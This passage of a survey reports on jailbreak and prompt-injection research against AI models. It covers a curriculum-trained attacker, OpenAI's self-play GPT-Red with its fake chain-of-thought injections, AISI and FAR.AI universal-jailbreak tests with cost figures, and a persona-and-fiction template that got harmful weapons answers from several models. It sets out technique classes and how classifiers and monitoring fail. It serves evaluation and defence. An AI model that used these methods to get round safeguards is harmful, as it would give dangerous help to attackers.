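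In the first experiment, each attacker learned to get an answer to one request. The researchers chose requests on which an attacker without this training had failed thousands of times. For each target, the table gives the lowest and highest average success rates across four requests.

| Target | Direct training | Propensity bound | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B without reasoning | 0% | 0–10% | Under 1% to 50% |
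| Gemma 4 31B with reasoning | 0% | 0% | Under 1% to 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0–16% | About 0% | 26–61% |

The curriculum had the highest average in all 12 comparisons, although it hardly succeeded in a few of them. Results also varied between training runs, and some runs on Gemma found nothing.

The second experiment trained one attacker on eight requests and tested it on 39 others. Here the older method did better on both targets.

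| Method | Gemma 4 31B, unseen requests | gpt-oss-120b, unseen requests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct training | 7.0% | 56.4% |
| Curriculum | 44.2% | 54.3% |
| Propensity bound | 60.0% | 62.8% |

On gpt-oss-120b, even direct training slightly outperformed the curriculum. A mixed set of requests probably includes some easy ones, which give the attacker early successes to build on. Raising the difficulty gradually therefore seems to help most when an attacker has a single hard goal and no easier ones to learn from.

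This doesn't explain why the propensity bound did so badly on single requests. The attacker model often refused to write attacks. Removing those refusals led to success in only one of three further runs, and quadrupling the prompts per batch did not help in any.

The attackers' prompts were less novel than the training method. Burzyński and colleagues read prompts that had succeeded against the reasoning version of Gemma and found similar ideas across separate runs. Many prompts gave the target the role of a scientific expert, professor or tutor and presented the request as coursework, research or quality control. In one run they followed closely, the attacker switched from openly hostile scenarios to academic ones as the target became harder to jailbreak.

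These are role-play and context camouflage, two of the familiar techniques. An attacker that fails with them may have used them badly, and a better one might get further before it needs a cipher. The researchers inspected examples but did not count how often each role occurred, so this is only a reason for caution about calling a technique exhausted. It also doesn't show that the same roles would work on the best-protected commercial models.

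The success rates are uncertain because gpt-oss-120b was both a target and the judge. Other judge models agreed with its verdicts 77.7% to 89.6% of the time and tended to score its answers lower. The method also requires a target whose weights the attacker can modify, but a single-request run on an open model cost only about $50.

### An attacker that trains alongside its targets

A company can modify its own models, so it can let the target improve while the attacker learns. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI did this with an internal attacker model of the same name. Most of the attacker's training focused on prompt injection, such as a hidden instruction in an email that makes an AI agent send private data to a stranger.

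GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train against each other. The attacker tries an injection, sees the defender's response and revises the injection before submitting a final version. It earns a reward if the final attack works and obeys the rules about what a real attacker could change. The defender earns a reward for resisting the attack and completing its original task, so it can't do well by refusing to work. When the defender learns to block one strategy, the attacker succeeds less often until it finds another. The defender's improvement therefore provides a curriculum for the attacker without a series of weakened copies.

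In early experiments with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* describes a related difficulty in earlier work, where automated attackers tended either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that did not work. With several defenders, each resistant to different attacks, GPT-Red learned to look for each model's particular weakness. Some attacks it found against one defender failed against others, much as AutoRISE's cipher worked on GPT-5.4 but not on o4-mini.

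Early in training, the attacker used simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. Later it found a more elaborate method, fake chain-of-thought, in which the injected text imitates the target's own reasoning, so the target treats the attacker's conclusion as one it has already reached. Another research group independently discovered the same attack at about the same time.

GPT-Red's training began from GPT-5.5, so comparing the two models shows the effect of that training. Both attacked a coding agent on ten tasks that involved stealing data. They made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. The targets were identical, so the stall must have come from the attacker, although each model had only three runs.

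OpenAI also repeated part of a 2025 competition in which people had tried to inject instructions into GPT-5.1. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red: Unlocking Self-Improvement for Robustness* (2026), GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, versus 13% for the human testers. Part of the advantage came from being able to test and revise attacks. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the humans with a single attempt and did much better once it could query the target. Wallace and colleagues caution that people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would not try.

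### Do the gains reach attacks that GPT-Red did not write?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which are placed in a user's or developer's message. The success rate of the fake chain-of-thought attack fell from about 95% on GPT-5.1 to under 10%. A model should do well against the attacker it trained with, so these figures are weak evidence of resistance to other attacks.

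Wallace and colleagues ran several harder tests. They trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out one dataset from each area of use, and all of agentic coding. Resistance in these tests rose above 50% and reached 89% at best. The training carried over to new situations, but less completely than one might expect from the 0.05% figure. GPT-Red had also still written the attacks used in these tests.

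OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against human attacks using the prompts from the 2025 competition. GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, and the one apparent success was a grading error. This is the most direct evidence that the gains extend beyond GPT-Red's own attacks. However, the competitors had written those prompts for earlier models and could not adapt them to GPT-5.6. OpenAI also acknowledges that its latest models had already reached the ceiling of commonly used robustness tests.

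Comparisons between releases also don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution, because GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1 in many other ways. A smaller experiment gives better evidence of cause. The researchers trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model, a fixed model that could query the defender, and a model that learned through self-play. The defender trained through self-play improved fastest and was the most resistant to direct injection in separate tests at the end.

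*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes similar academic work in which one model played both attacker and defender. It reports more varied attacks and safety improvements of up to 95% across 12 benchmarks.

The benefit is less certain for jailbreaks than for injections. Wallace and colleagues write that GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks spread over several turns. In jailbreak training, the judge scores how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible, which eases the sparse-reward problem. But the system rejects attacks that don't look like plausible user conversations. That rule keeps the training realistic, but it probably also excludes many ciphers and long runs of invented examples. A model trained this way could become much better at refusing a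 harmful request from someone claiming to be a professor without learning much about the structural attacks that worked on GPT-5.4 and o4-mini.

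## What testers find in deployed systems

People who use Claude or ChatGPT interact with both a trained model and the safeguards around it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection in addition to the model's training. On two of the three GPT-5.6 models, classifiers that read the model's internal activity can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. Other systems scan certain conversations and block unsafe output, and automated checks look for suspicious patterns across conversations. A prompt that jailbreaks the model by itself may therefore fail against the product.

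### Jailbreaks that take experts longer to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attacks deployed AI systems in cooperation with their developers. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), its testers found a universal jailbreak for each system they tested. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards.

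The time they needed varied enormously. The table combines figures from the report and from a talk by Davies, whose team does this testing.

| Comparison | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two systems released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two developers, biological misuse | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |
| One model, other harms and biological misuse | About 10 minutes | About 5 hours |

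In the first comparison, the testers broke the older system with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new universal jailbreak for the newer one. The laboratory studies found the same pattern, but these were products with all their safeguards running. The comparison covers only two systems, which AISI doesn't name, and one of the most heavily defended subjects. The last row shows that changing the subject can matter almost as much as changing the system.

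Expert time is a rough measure, as Davies says. His testers also develop better attacks as the defences improve, so the same team with its older skills might have needed longer than seven hours. Testers can also have advantages that ordinary attackers lack. When AISI tested OpenAI's biosecurity safeguards, OpenAI gave the testers versions of the model with some guardrails removed, let them read the reasoning of its safety monitors, and switched off some protections and enforcement. An outsider might need much longer to find the same jailbreak, but once someone has found it, others can reuse it until the developer fixes the weakness.

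AISI found little evidence that greater capability alone makes models safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance between models. Davies attributes the large improvements to investment in defences such as separate classifiers. This is evidence that the capability gap between attacker and target is not the main reason familiar attacks have become less effective. AISI adds that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it can process a language or code that a weaker monitoring model can't.

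The Decoder reports that in a later test, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had provided, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. According to Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, which draws on OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of pre-release testing, some within hours. OpenAI says it reproduced and mitigated the attacks AISI reported. In February 2026, AISI announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

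### FAR.AI's test of 1,500 combinations

FAR.AI, a research non-profit, asked how well products resist cheap attacks that need little or no expertise. For its *AI Security Leaderboard*, it collected 67 techniques, mostly from papers, public code and online forums. Twenty-three carry the harmful request, and the others add something to it, such as a persona, invented examples, an encoding or a fixed follow-up message. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

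In June and July 2026, FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had put together, all of them static attacks. The requests covered five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats), with 72 in each. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in any one domain. To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain, then tested the promising ones on 24 and finally on all 72.

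| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 1.8%. Both sets of attacks did best on almost the same pairs of model and domain. The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, mainly by leaving out techniques that contributed little.

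FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 in this test. AISI had found one for GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work. OpenAI may have fixed the weakness in the meantime, but the two tests also measured different things. FAR.AI did not adapt its attacks to the target's replies, so a model can get a perfect score on its test and still be vulnerable to an expert who does.

### What "cost to jailbreak" measures

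The costs in the table are averages:

average cost = total spent on testing ÷ universal jailbreaks found

FAR.AI appears to have spent roughly $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 on those against Gemini 3.1 Pro. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak, and many of the successful combinations may be small variations on one another.

FAR.AI therefore made a second estimate, for an attacker who tries each combination on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100, and stops at the first that proves reliable. The estimate also accounts for near-duplicates. It puts the cost of a universal jailbreak at $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. These ranges exclude biology, where the random search found no universal jailbreak on any of the four models.

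The claim that both models broke for under $300 therefore holds for the average cost, but not for Gemini on the second estimate. The measure also affects which domain looks weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, puts the cost of breaking Grok in cybersecurity at only $24, but on the second estimate cybersecurity is Grok's second most expensive domain, after biology. Grok was cheaper to break than Gemini on both measures.

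The announcement also describes $58 as enough for an attack that extracted harmful information in every domain. The technical results do not support this, because a jailbreak counted if it was universal in at least one domain, and no random combination was universal in biology.

Both measures count only the price of the queries for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. They leave out the attacker's time and the risk that the company notices the traffic and closes the account. They are better for comparing models than for estimating what a newcomer would spend.

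For Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI gives a cost of more than $14,000. This is a statistical bound based on finding nothing. If a share p of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none among 1,000 random ones would be

(1 − p)^1000

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. FAR.AI can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 such combinations are universal jailbreaks, and converts that limit into a minimum search cost. The bound is the same for both models, so it can't show which is safer. It also doesn't apply to attackers who use other methods.

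### Could the judge have hidden some jailbreaks?

FAR.AI checked its automated judge against human labels on 600 answers. The judge wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. If the judge missed successes at that rate throughout, an attack that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%, below the 75% threshold for counting as universal.

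In biology, the judge missed 33% of successes. At that rate, an attack that always worked would score only about 67% on average. The miss rate must be lower for very effective attacks, because hundreds of combinations passed the threshold on Grok and Gemini. Even so, the judge's errors may partly explain the lack of universal jailbreaks in biology.

Judge errors are much less likely to explain the results for the Anthropic and OpenAI models. FAR.AI staff read 100 randomly chosen answers from each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no successful jailbreaks. With these samples, the true success rate could still be as high as about 4%. A model could also answer many individual requests without having a universal jailbreak, since an attack that works on half of a domain's requests does not count as universal.

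### Why Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held

FAR.AI attributes the strong results to more than a year of work on layered defences. Anthropic introduced its classifiers with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced a similar system with ChatGPT Agent two months later. The explanation is plausible, but FAR.AI tested only complete products and could not measure what each layer contributed.

OpenAI's own tests suggest that the outer layers matter a good deal. When OpenAI attacked GPT-5.6 Sol without the full set of safeguards, the model was about as resistant as GPT-5.5. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests. This appears to be the model's own refusal rate, which would leave the other 41% for the classifiers to catch. FAR.AI used different attacks, so its result is not directly comparable, but refusals alone are unlikely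 to have produced Sol's perfect result in FAR.AI's tests.

Before the release, OpenAI had also used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. Such a search should find attacks like FAR.AI's random combinations first.

### One prompt made from long-known techniques

In a separate test, an independent researcher tried a single prompt template on 23 models from seven developers. The template began as part of a tool for generating training data for AI monitors. In September 2025, the researcher noticed that it could be turned into a jailbreak, and converting it took a few hours. It combines fiction, a persona, a structured format and appeals to authority, each of which others had already documented separately.

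The researcher inserted 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks into the template and counted an attempt as a success only if the answer got the highest possible score from a model judge. The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests to the nine most vulnerable models. It never produced a top-scoring answer from Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 or from three recent Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5. An older Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, answered every request.

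The researcher has shared the template with developers but not published it, so others cannot easily repeat the test. The results come from one run per setting, with one judge. A biologist who reviewed some of the answers from Gemini and Grok models found that the instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong but still contained extensive detail on dangerous topics. The success rates therefore overstate how often an attacker would get a complete and correct answer, but not how often the safeguards failed.

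The test results also suggest which safeguards worked. An empty reply usually means that a filter blocked the answer. Muse Spark returned empty replies to 114 of the 179 jailbreak prompts with reasoning off and to all 179 with reasoning on, so Meta may be monitoring the model's reasoning. Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model without such filters, answered almost every request.

Filters were only part of the Anthropic models' defence. They blocked about half of the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 but none of those to Haiku 4.5, which still resisted the template completely. Haiku's safety training was apparently enough by itself, unless the model also has a filter whose output looks like an ordinary refusal.

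Opus 4.6 also answered 15 of the requests when the researcher made them directly, mostly on the grounds that the information was already public. It fully answered none of them when they were placed inside the template. This is further evidence that some models treat signs of a jailbreak as a reason to refuse.

Turning on reasoning had different effects on different models. It reduced the template's success from 99% to 24% on Kimi K2.5 and from 20% to zero on Kimi K3, which explicitly identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning records. But on Gemini 2.5 Flash, success rose from 92% to 99%. If a model has already accepted the request, extra reasoning may make its answer more detailed.

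### Which old techniques still work?

These two tests suggest that old techniques can still work. FAR.AI built its 697 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly from public techniques, and other people had already documented every part of the single template. The exact wording of a published prompt seems to stop working first. FAR.AI adapted most of its techniques instead of copying them because it expected developers to have blocked widely shared prompts. This fits the difference between fixed and fresh role-play in Franco's study of Claude models.

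Combining old techniques can also make them work again, as RedDarwin's results on GPT-5.6 Luna showed. But neither of these tests shows that combining them is enough against the best-protected products. None of FAR.AI's combinations became a universal jailbreak on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and recent Anthropic models resisted the template.

Results on one attack can also be a poor guide to a model's general resistance. Grok 4.5 gave only one harmful answer when tested with the single template, and that answer was incomplete. Yet it had more universal jailbreaks than any other model on FAR.AI's current leaderboard. The researcher had begun reporting the template to developers in September 2025, so the company behind Grok may have fixed that weakness, although the researcher could not confirm this.

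A model's weak subjects also differ between attacks. With reasoning off, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave full answers to 26 of the template's 29 cybersecurity requests, a much higher share than in other subjects. But in FAR.AI's second estimate, Gemini was more expensive to jailbreak in cybersecurity than in any other domain except biology.

### General requests and guarded subjects

A classifier covers only the subjects its developer built it to recognise. OpenAI's activation classifiers for GPT-5.6 Sol focus on sensitive domains, and AISI found the same kind of specialisation across companies. Outside those domains, an attacker may face little more than the model's safety training.

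If the two layers fail independently, the chance that an attack succeeds is

success rate = share that gets past the model × share that gets past the classifier

Suppose 40% of jailbreak attempts get past the model, whatever the subject, and a classifier then lets through 5% of those about biological weapons. Attempts would succeed 2% of the time for biological weapons and 40% of the time for subjects without a classifier. A study of general harmful requests and a study of biological weapons could both be right and still reach opposite conclusions about the same product. In real systems, the model and the classifier probably don't fail independently, since a prompt in an unfamiliar code may get past both.

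If developers extended strict classifiers to every subject, the classifiers would block many more legitimate requests. AISI points out that a category is easier to defend when it has few harmless uses. Very few people need help making a pathogen more dangerous, but security staff regularly need to understand how an attack on a computer network works. OpenAI says its cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models, but also interfere with harmless work. Users can retry blocked prompts on a less capable model.

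Published results differ partly because testers cover different subjects and partly because they set different rules for the attack. RedDarwin's agent jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol on every request it tried, but it could adapt to the model's replies and use a different attack for each request. FAR.AI required one fixed attack to work on three-quarters of the requests in a domain. A product can therefore pass FAR.AI's test but fail RedDarwin's, even when both cover the same subjects.

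Developers may also strengthen safeguards in one subject without strengthening them in others. FAR.AI's expert found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on Grok 4.3 but none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. In the independent researcher's test, some Grok models mentioned a biological risk flag in their reasoning just before refusing, which suggests that xAI had added a protection for biology alone.

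### Bounties, fixes and account monitoring

Developers can respond to an attack without releasing a new model. Some run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to report jailbreaks. AISI lists these programmes among the ways to find attacks that are spreading online. OpenAI says it reproduces the jailbreaks people report, mitigates them and tests again. A published attack may therefore stop working on a hosted product before the model is replaced, which is another reason an attack's age is a poor guide to whether it still works. Developers can't fix copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, because they can't recall them.

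Reporting a jailbreak doesn't always lead to a fix. The independent researcher found that some companies had no clear way to report one, while others set conditions that made it hard to coordinate with their competitors. Some companies fixed the weakness, but others later released new models that still had it.

Rankings can change quickly when a company does act. F5 Labs (2026), part of a security company, gave Grok 4.3 a security score of 16.25 in its July index, while Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.08. In a later version of F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, the newer Grok 4.7 High scores 93.31 and ranks third. F5 and FAR.AI used different attacks, and Grok 4.5's results against the single template show how misleading one set of attacks can be. Even so, FAR.AI's July results may no longer describe the current Grok models.

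Account monitoring adds a protection that tests of individual prompts largely miss. An attacker who sends hundreds of suspicious prompts may lose access before finding one that works. OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests from accounts the company considers high-risk, and it monitors more of those users' activity. These measures should hinder automated searches most, because they depend on many failed attempts. But a patient attacker could spread the attempts over several accounts, and someone who already has a universal jailbreak needs few attempts.

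In OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, so the share that got past the model itself fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%. OpenAI also says that Astra resists jailbreaks better over longer exchanges. The company ran these tests itself and had trained Astra specifically to resist such attacks, so the results are weaker evidence about new kinds of attack. The improvement still matters because a stronger model leaves fewer attacks for the classifiers to catch.

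### A common scale for severity

Companies have lacked a shared way to decide which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic had drafted its own severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, and OpenAI said in September 2026 that it was working on a common one with other companies. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed such a system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the system rates a jailbreak by how much capability it gives an attacker, how broad its scope is and how easy it is to use. The system is modeled on CVSS, the standard way to score the severity of software flaws.

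These criteria capture differences between jailbreaks that a success rate does not. The independent researcher's template would presumably rate highly for scope and ease of use on the weakest models, since anyone who had it could insert almost any request. Its capability rating is less certain because some of the answers contained scientific mistakes. AISI's jailbreak for GPT-5.5 took six hours of expert work to find, but that is little indication of how hard it would be for someone else to use. Even when the success rate in a general test is low, one jailbreak could reliably help with a serious cyberattack.
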